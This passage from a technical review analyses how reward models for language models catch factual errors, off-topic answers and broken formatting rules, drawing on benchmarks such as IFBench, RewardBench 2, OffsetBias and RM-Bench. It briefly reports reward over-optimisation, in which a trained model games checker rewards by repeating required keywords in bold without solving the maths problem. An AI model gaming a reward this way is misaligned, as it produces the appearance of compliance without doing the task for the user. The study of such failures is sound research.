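The conflict shows up in training. Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model using only the verdicts of checking programs as the reward. In the table, AlpacaEval 2 measures general answer quality, and the other two columns measure how often the model follows checkable rules.

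| Reward used in training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checking programs only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checking programs and a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The model followed more rules but wrote worse answers. In an extreme example of this over-optimisation, the prompt contains a maths problem about flower prices and a list of required keywords, and the answer repeats the keywords in bold over and over without doing any calculation.

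For the last row, Pyatkin and colleagues combined the checkers' total $V$ with the score $S$ from a Tulu reward model:

$$F = \begin{cases} V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>7\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le 7\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0.\end{cases}$$

This explicitly decides whether compliance or quality takes priority, but oddly, the result can depend on the number of rules. If there is one rule, worth one point, a poor answer that follows it gets 0.5 and an excellent answer that breaks it gets 0. If there are two such rules, a poor answer that follows both gets 1.5, while a good answer that follows only one gets 2.

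The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score, and the prompt-substitution test showed that most of the variance in its scores comes from differences between prompts. For many prompts, all the answers may therefore fall on the same side of the threshold. When they do, the reward model doesn't affect the order of those with $V>0$.

### What the rules ask for

IFBench has 58 constraints in seven groups, and each constraint has a program that checks whether an answer follows it. The 300 test prompts combine these constraints with requests from real users, except in the "custom" group, where the prompts are complete tasks.

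| Group | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Count | Mention at least a given number of different people |
| Ratio | Use two statements for every question |
| Words | Never start two consecutive words with the same letter |
| Sentence | Make each sentence a fixed number of words longer than the last |
| Format | End every sentence with an emoji |
| Copy | Repeat a particular stretch of the prompt |
| Custom | List the countries of Africa in reverse alphabetical order |

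Malik and colleagues give "Answer without the letter u" as an example of a precise instruction. IFBench's published list has no ban on a single letter, but it has a similar but harder rule, which requires a paragraph whose words contain only one type of vowel. Some of its other rules are just as contrived, such as alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rules are contrived and that many of the constraints people really use have no simple check.

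Some groups of rules are much harder for language models to follow than others. Before the extra training, the Tulu model met 45% of the count rules, 35% of the format rules, 13% of the sentence rules and 7% of the word rules. These figures suggest that a reward model built on a similar language model starts with a weak grasp of word-level rules, but they don't show which violations it would miss, because spotting a violation is a different task from avoiding one.

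### One letter out of 66

Take the prompt "Why does bread go stale? Answer without the letter u." and these two answers:

> The starch in the loaf slowly recrystallises after baking, which makes it firm.

> The starch in the crumb slowly recrystallises after baking, which makes it firm.

Most readers would call the answers equally good, though a baker might slightly prefer "crumb", the right word for the soft inside of bread. A verifier can check for the letter "u" with one line of Python, `"u" not in response.lower()`. This returns True for the "loaf" answer and False for the "crumb" answer, which has a "u" as its 21st character. The check would be just as reliable on a fifty-page answer.

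A reward model has to treat the end of the prompt as a rule that applies to every word of the answer. It processes tokens rather than letters, and "crumb" may be a single token, so it must have learned that this token is spelled with a "u" and use that in the score. The penalty must also outweigh any preference for "crumb" as the more exact word. Only one of the answer's 66 letters breaks the rule, and the sentence sounds natural.

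Reward models may miss violations that a short program catches because they score a whole text at once, and the violation is a tiny part of what determines the score. This explanation is plausible, but the failures on RewardBench 2 don't prove it. A reward model could also detect the violation but give it too little weight, or it could have trained on pairs where the better answer rarely depended on such rules.

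### With and without a checklist

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of this hypothesis, although it covers generative judges rather than classifiers. It contains 842 instructions, with an average of 5.4 constraints each, and several answers to each instruction from a single language model. People or programs checked which constraints each answer met.

With several constraints, criteria can conflict again, since one answer may keep the length limit and another the required tone. Wen and colleagues count one answer as better only if it meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more. An answer that meets constraints 1 and 2 ranks above one that meets only constraint 1, but isn't ranked against one that meets only constraint 3. Reviewers also removed pairs whose answers clearly differed in style or writing quality.

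Judges ranked the answers in two ways. In one, they were given a checklist of the constraints and decided whether an answer met each one. In the other, they compared whole answers in pairs. The table shows the Kendall correlation with the correct order, which is 1 if every pair is in the right order, 0 if as many are right as wrong, and −1 if every pair is reversed.

| Model | With a checklist | Comparing or scoring whole answers |
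|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash (judge) | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GLM-4.6 (judge) | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| Qwen-3-32B (judge) | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (judge) | 0.238 | 0.054 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (classifier) | – | 0.133 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (classifier) | – | 0.124 |

All twelve judges that Wen and colleagues tested with and without the checklist did better with it. This fits the hypothesis, but the checklist both makes the judge consider one constraint at a time and gives it a list of constraints that people have already corrected. Wen and colleagues suspect that finding the constraints in a complex instruction is the harder part. The results on RewardBench 2 are consistent with this, since learned criteria raised GPT-OSS-120B's score much more than criteria the model wrote itself.

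With a checklist, judges generally did better on numerical and format constraints than on constraints of style or situation, though counting should be the hard part if a lack of precision were the main problem. However, most of these judges can count step by step in writing before they decide, which a classifier can't do. When Wen and colleagues switched off GLM-4.6's written reasoning, its correlation with the checklist fell from 0.422 to 0.284.

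Even with a checklist, the best judge, Gemini-3-Pro, scored only 0.609, compared with 0.755 for people. Many judges mark broken constraints as met. Since the answers met about 75% of the constraints, a judge that approved every one would get an F1 score of about 0.85 for met constraints. Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct got 0.84, but its F1 score for broken constraints was only 0.25.

Accuracy also fell when there were more constraints and when constraints depended on each other, for instance when a condition decided which rule applied. Answers from stronger language models were also harder to rank, probably because they were better and more alike.

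The Skywork classifier's correlation of 0.133 is very low. If there are no ties and the correlation covers only the labelled pairs, it corresponds to about 57% of pairs in the right order. The classifier does much better when the answer that breaks the instruction answers the wrong question. On LLMBar's adversarial part, where most of the wrong answers are off-topic, Wen and colleagues report 88.1% for the Skywork model and 88.7% for Gemini-3-Flash. On 444 pairs that test constraints, the figures are 62.8% and 80.2%, so the classifier is about as good as a strong judge at recognising the task but much worse at checking the details.

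If the system prompt requires lower case but the user asks for capitals, the correct answer in this test follows the system prompt. On a subset with many conflicts like this, 14 of 16 judges and reward models had a negative correlation, including the Skywork model at −0.489. Random scoring would give about zero. Wen and colleagues found that judges tended to prefer answers that obeyed the user, so these failures come from putting the wrong instruction first rather than from missing the instructions altogether. Someone who doesn't assume that system prompts take priority might not count them as failures.

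### When the prompt only implies what is wanted

Many requests don't state a rule for the answer to follow. Someone preparing legal documents and someone planning a talk for teenagers may both ask what armed robbery is, and should get different answers. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models adjust to such differences.

They started with 1,097 ordinary prompts and had language models write four answers to each, differing in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each answer, a language model then wrote a new prompt describing a situation in which that answer would be the best of the four. Two rewordings of each new prompt bring the total to 13,164.

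Each of the four answers is correct for one situation and wrong for the other three, so a reward model can't score above chance by favouring long or formal answers in general. A model that ranked the answers only by style would give the same ranking in every situation, and its top-ranked answer would be correct in one situation out of four. Its pairwise accuracy would be 50%, because across the four situations the correct answer would win three, two, one and none of its three comparisons with wrong answers, or six out of twelve.

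| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-4 accuracy | Same ranking for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (classifier) | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four (judge) | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four (judge) | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, rating each answer (judge) | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, rating each answer (judge) | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

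The best of the 24 systems picked the intended answer only about half the time. The older Tulu reward model reached 39.3% on best-of-4, and RM-Mistral-7B was at chance with 25.2%. The Skywork model in the table did best on chat prompts (56.1%) and worst on maths and code (42.0%). The maths and code answers are all correct, and Zhou and Li suspect there is less room for their style to vary.

The last column is a strict measure because it counts any change in the ranking, even if two answers only swap third and fourth place. Random rankings would agree across all three wordings less than 0.2% of the time, so the Skywork model's 58% shows considerable stability, though rewording still changed some part of its ranking in the other 42% of cases. Stability alone doesn't make a reward model good, since one that ignored the prompt would score 100%.

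The judges' figures may partly reflect how the judges were tested. Zhou and Li shuffled the four answers before asking a judge to rank them, so some of the instability may come from the order of the answers rather than the wording of the prompt. They also count ties as failures, which lowers the measured accuracy of judges that rate each answer from 1 to 10. One small judge got only 30% of pairs right this way, far below chance, probably because of ties.

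The labels are less certain than those of a program that checks for the letter "u". Language models judged whether each prompt suited its answer, and people inspected a random 20% of the items. In the armed robbery example, the prompt requests a precise legal definition, and the intended answer says the crime involves "the use of a weapon or threats of violence". The answer's style fits the request better than its content does, because a lawyer could object that threats without a weapon make the crime robbery, but not armed robbery.

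Choosing a fitting style and checking explicit rules seem to be different skills. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 66.3% on Precise Instruction Following, against 50.0% for the Qwen3-8B version, but it is slightly behind on Zhou and Li's test, at 46.6% to 49.2%.

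## Why do reward models differ in which errors they catch?

Reward models differ mostly because their developers train them on different labelled pairs of responses. If the people or language models that label the pairs overlook false claims, the reward model will learn to overlook them too. If few of the rejected responses are off-topic, it has few examples from which to learn to recognise that error. The language model it is built on also affects which errors it catches, especially factual ones.

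### What annotators penalise

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how much different errors lower people's ratings. They took 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them by four language models. One group of crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) checked each text for ten types of error. A separate group rated the texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria seemed important to them. A regression then estimated a weight $w_j$ for each type of error:

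$$\text{rating} \approx b - \sum_j w_j e_j,$$

where $e_j$ is 1 if the text contains error $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The weight is the number of points that the error costs.

Refusing a reasonable request lowered annotators' scores the most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information from the request lowered them much less. Four of the ten errors had a weight of zero, but this doesn't show that annotators ignored them. Each occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts, and Hosking and colleagues used lasso regression, which shrinks all weights towards zero and can easily miss rare errors. In the most common version of the method, with the setting they used, an error that occurs in 1% of texts must lower the score by more than about one point to get a nonzero weight.

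As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some completely off-topic responses, which the same language model had written for different requests. Annotators rated these below the other response in over 97% of cases. But they also marked more of them as factually wrong, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators form a first impression of a response and then see errors that fit it.

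A confident tone made factual errors harder to notice. In a second experiment, with 1,500 texts, the researchers gave the language models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively. They also checked 300 examples of each error type themselves. Crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall and missed even more in assertive texts. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Tone had no significant effect on crowdworkers' judgements of relevance or formatting. A preference for confident writing is therefore likely to hide false claims in preference data, but not off-topic answers or broken format rules.

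*Style Over Substance* (2023) reports an even weaker reaction to factual errors. When crowdworkers judged accuracy, short correct answers got a rating of 963, and short answers with several major factual errors got 955. These are Elo ratings, familiar from chess, which are a Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. A lead of $d$ points means a probability of winning of

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}},$$

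which is about 51% for a lead of 8 points. A reward model that reproduced these judgements would put the correct answer ahead by a margin of only 0.05. To reproduce the 97% for off-topic answers, it would need a margin of about 3.5. The two studies used different texts and tasks, so this is only a rough comparison. Expert annotators were much better at spotting factual errors, though they also missed some.

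Some large preference datasets use labels from a language model instead of crowdworkers. Whatever their source, the labels strongly affect the reward model. When Malik and colleagues reversed preferences in some of their training data, one of the resulting reward models averaged 6.1% on RewardBench 2, far below random scoring.

### Two datasets with opposite strengths

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models for RewardBench 2 to see how results changed with the base model, the mix of preference data, the learning rate (how far each training step changes the model) and the number of passes through the data.

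They used two preference mixtures. The Tulu mixture has 270,000 pairs of responses from many language models, and GPT-4o decided which response in each pair was better. The Skywork mixture has 80,000 pairs that its developers selected from existing preference datasets. The table shows the best-of-4 accuracy, in per cent, of the best run for each combination of base model and data. SFT (supervised fine-tuning) means that the base model had learned from example answers but not yet from preferences.

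| Base model | Training data | Factuality | Precise Instruction Following | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 74.3 | 35.6 | 71.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 62.9 | 37.5 | 93.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Both | 73.3 | 38.8 | 88.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 75.4 | 45.0 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork | 62.5 | 38.1 | 92.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 74.3 | 44.4 | 90.7 |
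| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Tulu | 69.1 | 31.9 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Skywork | 60.6 | 31.9 | 83.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Both | 74.7 | 44.4 | 81.4 |
| Tulu 3 70B SFT | Tulu | 79.6 | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B SFT | Both | 80.8 | 36.9 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Both | 81.3 | 41.9 | 86.5 |

Reward models trained on the Tulu data are better at catching factual errors, while those trained on the Skywork data are better at catching off-topic answers. Malik and colleagues found this with all five small base models they tried, including two later versions of the small Tulu model. Models trained on the Skywork data scored 9 to 13 points lower on Factuality and 7 to 22 points higher on Focus than those trained on the Tulu data.

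For the small Tulu model, the choice of training data even reverses the order of the two error types. When trained on Tulu data, it scores higher on Factuality than on Focus, unlike any of the 21 leading systems on the 2025 list. The gap is only 3 points, with a margin of error of about 6, so it would prove little alone, but the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model has a 16-point gap in the same direction.

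The order also depends on how long training lasts. After one pass through the Tulu data at the middle learning rate, the small Tulu model scored 70.3% on Factuality and 59.8% on Focus, and the Qwen model scored 73.3% and 63.2%. A second pass raised their Focus scores by 12 and 13 points, and raised that of the Tulu model with Skywork data from 82.6% to 93.7%. Factuality rose by 4 points in one of these three cases, stayed the same in another and fell by 4 in the third. At the highest learning rate, a second pass didn't improve Focus.

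Precise Instruction Following has the lowest score in all 18 combinations, between 31.9% and 45.0%. Neither mixture is consistently better for it, and with only 160 prompts, most of the differences could be chance. The best released classifier scores 66.3%, so higher scores are possible, but switching between these two mixtures isn't enough to reach that level.

A reward model trained on both mixtures keeps most of the advantage of each. For the small Tulu model, adding the Skywork pairs to the Tulu data raised Focus by almost 18 points and lowered Factuality by only 1, although Skywork pairs made up less than a quarter of the total. This suggests that the Tulu data lack good examples of off-topic answers, and that learning to catch one type of error doesn't have to make a reward model worse at catching the other.

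The Tulu data's advantage on Factuality may be partly artificial. GPT-4o labelled the Tulu pairs and also made the first judgement of which Factuality answers were accurate. A reward model that has learned GPT-4o's judgements could do better on Factuality even where GPT-4o is wrong. Claude's agreement reduces this problem but can't remove mistakes that both models make. The two mixtures also differ in size, prompts and response writers, so the runs don't show which feature of the data causes the difference.

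### What the base model contributes

Larger base models were better at catching factual errors but worse at catching off-topic answers. In each of the table's three comparisons between 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models trained on the same data, the larger model scored 5 to 8 points higher on Factuality, 4 to 11 points lower on Focus, and 2 to 3 points lower on Precise Instruction Following.

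The gain on Factuality probably comes from the larger language model, which usually contains more factual knowledge that the reward model inherits. Recognising an off-topic answer takes little specialist knowledge, so a larger model helps less there, but that doesn't explain why Focus got worse. One possible reason is that Malik and colleagues tuned the training settings on small models and tried only a few on the large ones, so the large models may not have reached their best scores.

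The underlying model's earlier training also matters. Malik and colleagues compared reward models built on Llama and Qwen with and without instruction training, using both preference mixtures each time. In both families, the instruction-trained version scored 8 points higher on Precise Instruction Following (44.4% and 36.2%). That is only 13 prompts, but chance is a less likely explanation because both families showed the same gain. On Focus, the Llama model gained 7.5 points and the Qwen model only 0.6.

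### Adding pairs with particular errors

The most direct way to teach a reward model to catch an error is to add training pairs in which the rejected response contains it. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of such pairs after finding that judge models often prefer a wrong answer with an appealing style. They first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers with a particular appealing feature, but it was hard to get ones that were difficult enough, and asking for a particular error worked better.

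The off-topic pairs were built with a method adapted from LLMBar's GPTInst. GPT-4 rewrote the instruction and answered the new version, and that answer became the rejected response. GPT-4 also checked that the two instructions were for different tasks. The chosen response came from the weaker GPT-3.5 or from the dataset that supplied the instruction, so the rejected response is usually the more polished of the two.

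For the other pairs, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with one of five errors. Each request included an example answer to the prompt "Describe a type of bird".

| Requested error | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Wrong fact | A good description of the kookaburra, except that it is "native to Korea" |
| Incomplete answer | One sentence on the kookaburra's size and origin |
| Irrelevant material | The same sentence, followed by remarks on Australian tourism |
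| Missing a necessary part | A description of birds in general that doesn't focus on any one type |
| Deviation from the instruction | The same description of birds in general |

The last two errors share an example, so the categories are not very distinct. None of the examples breaks a checkable rule, such as a word limit. Even "deviation from the instruction" means missing the point of the question, which is close to being off-topic. Training on these pairs would probably do little to help a reward model catch the kind of violation in Precise Instruction Following.

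Park and colleagues then filtered the pairs in two steps. They used GPT-4 to check whether each deliberately wrong answer was in fact wrong. They then had GPT-3.5 and a judge trained on ordinary preference data pick the better response in each pair, and dropped the pairs that both got right. The filtering removed about 60% of the generated pairs and left 8,504 difficult ones. The rejected response is off-topic in 3,062 of these and contains a requested error in the other 5,442.

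To test the dataset, Park and colleagues started from an existing reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM. They trained a second one on about 71,500 pairs from the first model's training data plus the OffsetBias pairs, then merged the two by blending their parameters in equal parts. On Chat Hard, the part of the first RewardBench with many off-topic answers, the original model scored 65.1% and the merged model scored 80.7%, or about 71 more correct pairs out of 456. Accuracy on the easier Chat part fell slightly, from 99.4% to 97.2%.

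Park and colleagues also wrote EvalBiasBench, a set of 80 cases in which the worse response has one feature that might appeal to a judge. They counted each case twice, once for each order of the responses. Order doesn't affect a reward model that scores each response separately, so the results below count each case once.

| What makes the wrong answer appealing | Cases | Correct, original model | Correct, with OffsetBias |
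|---|---|---|---|
| It is longer | 17 | 7 | 14 |
| It has specific details, such as a cited study | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| It invents content when the prompt's text is missing | 13 | 7 | 6 |
| It continues a supplied text and ignores the task | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| It answers a question inside the supplied text | 12 | 7 | 10 |
| It gives familiar knowledge that doesn't fit the request | 12 | 11 | 7 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from cases with longer answers and cases with questions inside a text. The drop on familiar knowledge, from 91.7% to 58.3%, is a net loss of only four cases, which chance could easily produce. Park and colleagues take it as a sign that their pairs don't cover every weakness, which is reasonable because they never asked for wrong answers of this kind.

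The gain on Chat Hard is too large to be chance, but it has several possible causes. Merging two reward models can improve accuracy by itself, and Park and colleagues don't report a merged model without OffsetBias pairs for comparison. GPT-4 also wrote about 88% of the rejected responses in the dataset, so the reward model may have learned to mark down GPT-4's style, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. This would help on Chat Hard, where other OpenAI models wrote many of the rejected responses.

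Park and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that each kind of pair has its own effect. They trained a generative judge built on Llama 3 8B with all the OffsetBias pairs, then left out either the off-topic pairs or those with a requested error. All figures are pairwise accuracy. The HHH test covers helpful, honest and harmless answers, and MT-Bench contains people's preferences between chatbot answers.

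| Training data | LLMBar | HHH | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All OffsetBias pairs | 81.4% | 88.7% | 80.5% |
| Without off-topic pairs | 67.2% | 88.5% | 80.1% |
| Without requested errors | 77.6% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

Removing the off-topic pairs from the training data lowered scores by 14 points on LLMBar, where many wrong answers are off-topic, and barely changed them on the other tests. Removing the requested errors lowered scores by 3 to 5 points on every test. Training on the off-topic pairs greatly improves a narrow skill, probably because Park and colleagues made them in almost the same way as some of the test pairs.

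Adding the whole OffsetBias dataset to ordinary training also helped much more on some LLMBar sets than on others. The judge's accuracy rose by 17 points on Neighbor and 18 on GPTInst, where the wrong answers respond to a different question. It rose by only 1 point on GPTOut, where GPT-4 was asked directly for a wrong answer, even though most OffsetBias pairs come from similar requests. GPTOut has only 47 pairs, so the test could have missed a moderate improvement.

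The Skywork mixture draws on existing preference datasets, so it may contain pairs like these. If it does, they could explain much of its advantage on Focus, where the wrong answers also come from rewritten prompts. A fair test would train two reward models on the Skywork data, one with such pairs and one with the same number of ordinary pairs instead. Without that comparison, differences in prompts, labels or response quality are equally plausible explanations.

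### Rewarding fit with the prompt

Another approach changes the training method so that the reward model's scores depend more on the prompt. RRM, an existing method that Lu and colleagues used for comparison, adds artificial pairs that contrast matched and mismatched prompts and responses. Some of these pairs are labeled neutral. For example, a neutral label on two responses that don't fit the prompt trains the reward model not to score one higher for its length or tone.

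Lu and colleagues' own method uses the decoder that tries to reconstruct the prompt from a response. If $m$ is the margin between the chosen and rejected responses and $e_c$ and $e_r$ are their reconstruction errors, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(m + k(e_c - e_r)\big),$$

where $k$ sets the strength of the signal. Suppose $m$ is 1. In ordinary training, the pair's effect on the scores is proportional to $1-\sigma(1)$, or 0.27. If the chosen response fits the prompt better and the added term is −1, this rises to 0.50. If the rejected response fits better and the term is +1, it falls to 0.12. The reward model therefore learns more from pairs in which the better response is also the one that fits the prompt.

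The method can't do the same for factual errors. The question is as easy to guess from the false version of the stale-bread answer as from the true one, so the two reconstruction errors would be nearly equal and the added term close to zero. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their signal may favour responses that are on topic but wrong.

This table shows pairwise accuracy on three parts of the first RewardBench for reward models built on Gemma 2.

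| Model size | Training | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Ordinary | 54.8% | 83.2% | 66.2% |
| 2B | RRM | 57.2% | 68.9% | 79.5% |
| 2B | Prompt signal | 59.0% | 79.1% | 71.6% |
| 9B | Ordinary | 63.4% | 89.7% | 82.9% |
| 9B | RRM | 68.0% | 81.0% | 91.4% |
| 9B | Prompt signal | 68.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% |

Both methods raise accuracy on Chat Hard by only 2 to 6 points, while OffsetBias raised it by almost 16 on a different reward model. Both lower accuracy on Safety, where many correct answers are refusals, and RRM lowers it by 9 to 14 points. Lu and colleagues had to adapt RRM because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't allow for neutral labels, so the original version might do better.

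The largest gains are on Reasoning, which is surprising because the methods target off-topic answers. That part includes the maths pairs with human-written correct answers, so a reward model that stopped favouring the typical style of language models would do better on them even if it got no better at maths.

### Recording how much worse an answer is

Annotators who grade the difference between two answers could mark a poaching recipe as "significantly worse" and an answer with one wrong number as only "slightly worse". Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, propose a way to use such grades without choosing in advance how large a margin each grade should have. Their model learns a threshold $\zeta_k$ for each grade $k$ and predicts

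$$P(\text{at least } k \text{ grades better}) = \sigma(m-\zeta_k).$$

If the threshold were 0.5 for "slightly better" and 3 for "significantly better", a margin of 2 would give an 82% chance of at least "slightly better" and a 27% chance of "significantly better".

The results vary with the base model. With Llama 3.1 8B and the HelpSteer2 dataset, the best version of the method scored 72.8% on Chat Hard, while three simpler ways of using the grades scored 58% to 66%. With Zephyr 7B, the same version scored only 60.3%, below all three simpler methods (66% to 70%). Afsharrad and colleagues report results by benchmark category, not by error type, so their tests don't show whether grades help with factual errors or broken instructions.

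Grades also fail to reflect errors that annotators overlook. Afsharrad and colleagues found that their method still worked well when they shifted the grades by one level or replaced a quarter of them at random. But neither test covers grading mistakes concentrated in one type of error, such as those made by annotators who overlook confident false claims, and there is little reason to expect the method to correct them.

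### Can margins be compared between models?

Afsharrad and colleagues compared how badly two reward models failed when they ranked a pair wrongly. Both were built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on HelpSteer2. The one with ordinary Bradley-Terry training made 433 errors on RewardBench, with an average margin of 3.83 in favour of the wrong response. The one trained on grades made 282 errors, with an average margin of 0.50. They conclude that the second model's errors are 87% less severe and mostly concern ambiguous cases.

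The drop in the number of errors is a real improvement, but the smaller margins may not be. Suppose one reward model has margins of 6, 4 and −4 on three pairs, and another has margins of 0.6, 0.4 and −0.4. The second model's margin on the pair it gets wrong is 90% smaller, but both models rank every pair the same way.

If a reward model ranks all its training pairs correctly, the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the scale of its scores, because doubling every score always lowers the loss. For a pair with a margin of 2, the loss falls from 0.13 to 0.02. Doubling has the opposite effect on pairs in the wrong order, raising the loss from 2.13 to 4.02 for a margin of −2. The scale therefore depends on how many training pairs the model gets wrong and how long training lasts. Afsharrad and colleagues trained for eight passes, which gives an ordinary reward model plenty of time to spread its scores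 out.

They prove a similar result for their own method. If every training pair falls within the right thresholds, multiplying the scores and thresholds by any number above 1 lowers the loss. They prevent this growth with a penalty on large thresholds, which probably also keeps the margins small. Some of the 87% could therefore come from the penalty alone. A fair comparison would at least require dividing the errors by each model's typical margin size.

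Another option is to convert margins into probabilities, but this works only if the probabilities are accurate. Among pairs with a Bradley-Terry margin of 2, the higher-scoring response should be better about 88% of the time. A reward model could pass this check on average and still be overconfident about facts, so each type of error needs its own check. Without such checks, a margin of 3 for factual errors in one model and 1 in another doesn't show that the first penalises them more. It is more informative to compare each model's margins for factual errors and off-topic answers on the same prompts, then see whether the ratio of the two margins differs between models.

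## Does the correct answer stay on top when style, length and wording change?

The correct answer often loses its top rank when style, length or wording changes. In a 2024 test of 36 reward models on factual errors, 34 ranked the correct answer first more than half the time when both answers had the same style. When the wrong answer was longer or better formatted, 29 of the 36 ranked the wrong answer first more than half the time.

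A single correct ranking shows only that the error affected the scores more than the other differences between the two answers did. A wrong answer can therefore rank below the correct one when written in a plain style and above it when written in a more appealing one, as can an answer that breaks instructions. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat, scored by the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B.

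| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct: the cat illustrates quantum superposition | 4.48 |
| Wrong: the same sentence with "entanglement" instead of "superposition" | 4.47 |
| Wrong: the second sentence plus a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics | 4.66 |

The wrong word lowers the score by 0.01 points, and the extra clause, which explains nothing, raises it by 0.19. The Bradley-Terry probability that the correct answer is better falls from 50.2% against the short wrong answer to 45.5% against the longer one. The reward model would pass a test that compared the correct answer only with the short wrong one.

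### Nine versions of one comparison

RM-Bench makes such changes systematically. For its chat part, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 519 prompts about factual matters. They then showed it 23 examples of sentences with an error added, such as a third cruciate ligament in the knee or Ubuntu in a list of web browsers, and asked it to add an error to each of its own answers. People checked that each original answer was correct and that each altered one contained the error. Liu and colleagues kept only the 183 prompts that passed both checks. In the maths and code parts, the errors are ones GPT-4o made without being asked to.

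GPT-4o's original answers were detailed and used Markdown formatting, such as headings, bold text and lists. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each answer without the formatting, then summarise the unformatted version, so each answer exists in three styles. For chat prompts, the concise answers average 40 tokens and the detailed ones average between 350 and 490. They compared each of the three correct versions with each of the three wrong ones, which makes nine comparisons per prompt.

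| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The normal score is the average of the three comparisons with matching styles. In the easy comparisons, the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in the hard ones the wrong answer does. A reward model that scored answers only on style, with more elaborate answers scoring higher, would get 100% on easy, about 50% on normal and 0% on hard.

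FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, the reward model that Park and colleagues later improved with OffsetBias, was tested on 183 prompts, each with three easy, three normal and three hard comparisons. It ranked 512 of the 549 easy comparisons correctly (93.3%), 396 of the normal ones (72.1%) and 102 of the hard ones (18.6%). Since a prompt is consistently right only if all nine of its comparisons are, including the three hard ones, the model can be consistently right on at most 34 prompts (19%), despite its normal score of 72%.

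The table shows chat results for this model and five others, in per cent.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 93.3 | 72.1 | 18.6 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 94.0 | 80.7 | 39.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 94.7 | 80.0 | 33.9 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 86.2 | 75.4 | 52.1 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 55.6 | 67.4 | 66.7 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 72.9 | 82.7 | 80.3 |

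The OffsetBias pairs seem to have helped here too. The merged model scores 21 points higher on hard than the FsfairX model it started from, and 9 points higher on normal, where style can't explain much of the gain. This fits its better results on EvalBiasBench's cases with longer wrong answers.

By contrast, DPA-Mistral-7B does better on hard comparisons than on easy ones, so it tends to favour plainer answers. SOLAR is a chat model trained with direct preference optimisation, and it scores answers using its own word probabilities. It has the highest chat average of all 36 models (78.6%) and the smallest spread in this table, though its average over all of RM-Bench is only 64.8%.

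Not every failure on the hard chat comparisons is clearly a mistake. Someone who wants to understand Schrödinger's cat might reasonably prefer 400 useful words with one wrong term to a single correct sentence, but Liu and colleagues count only correctness. A preference for detail doesn't explain the results for code, where the detailed wrong answers are only about a quarter to a third longer than the concise correct ones. The Skywork model ranked only 30.7% of the hard code comparisons correctly, and 28.4% of the hard maths ones.

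Liu and colleagues emphasise that model's hard score of 46.6%, which is an average over chat, maths, code and safety. The first three scores are all below 34%, so safety must be about 93%. The average therefore greatly overstates how well the model resists style when the error is factual or mathematical.

### Reweighting the training pairs

Some of the preference for long answers comes from the training data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the longer response is preferred in 56–63% of pairs in open preference datasets, and that reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score.

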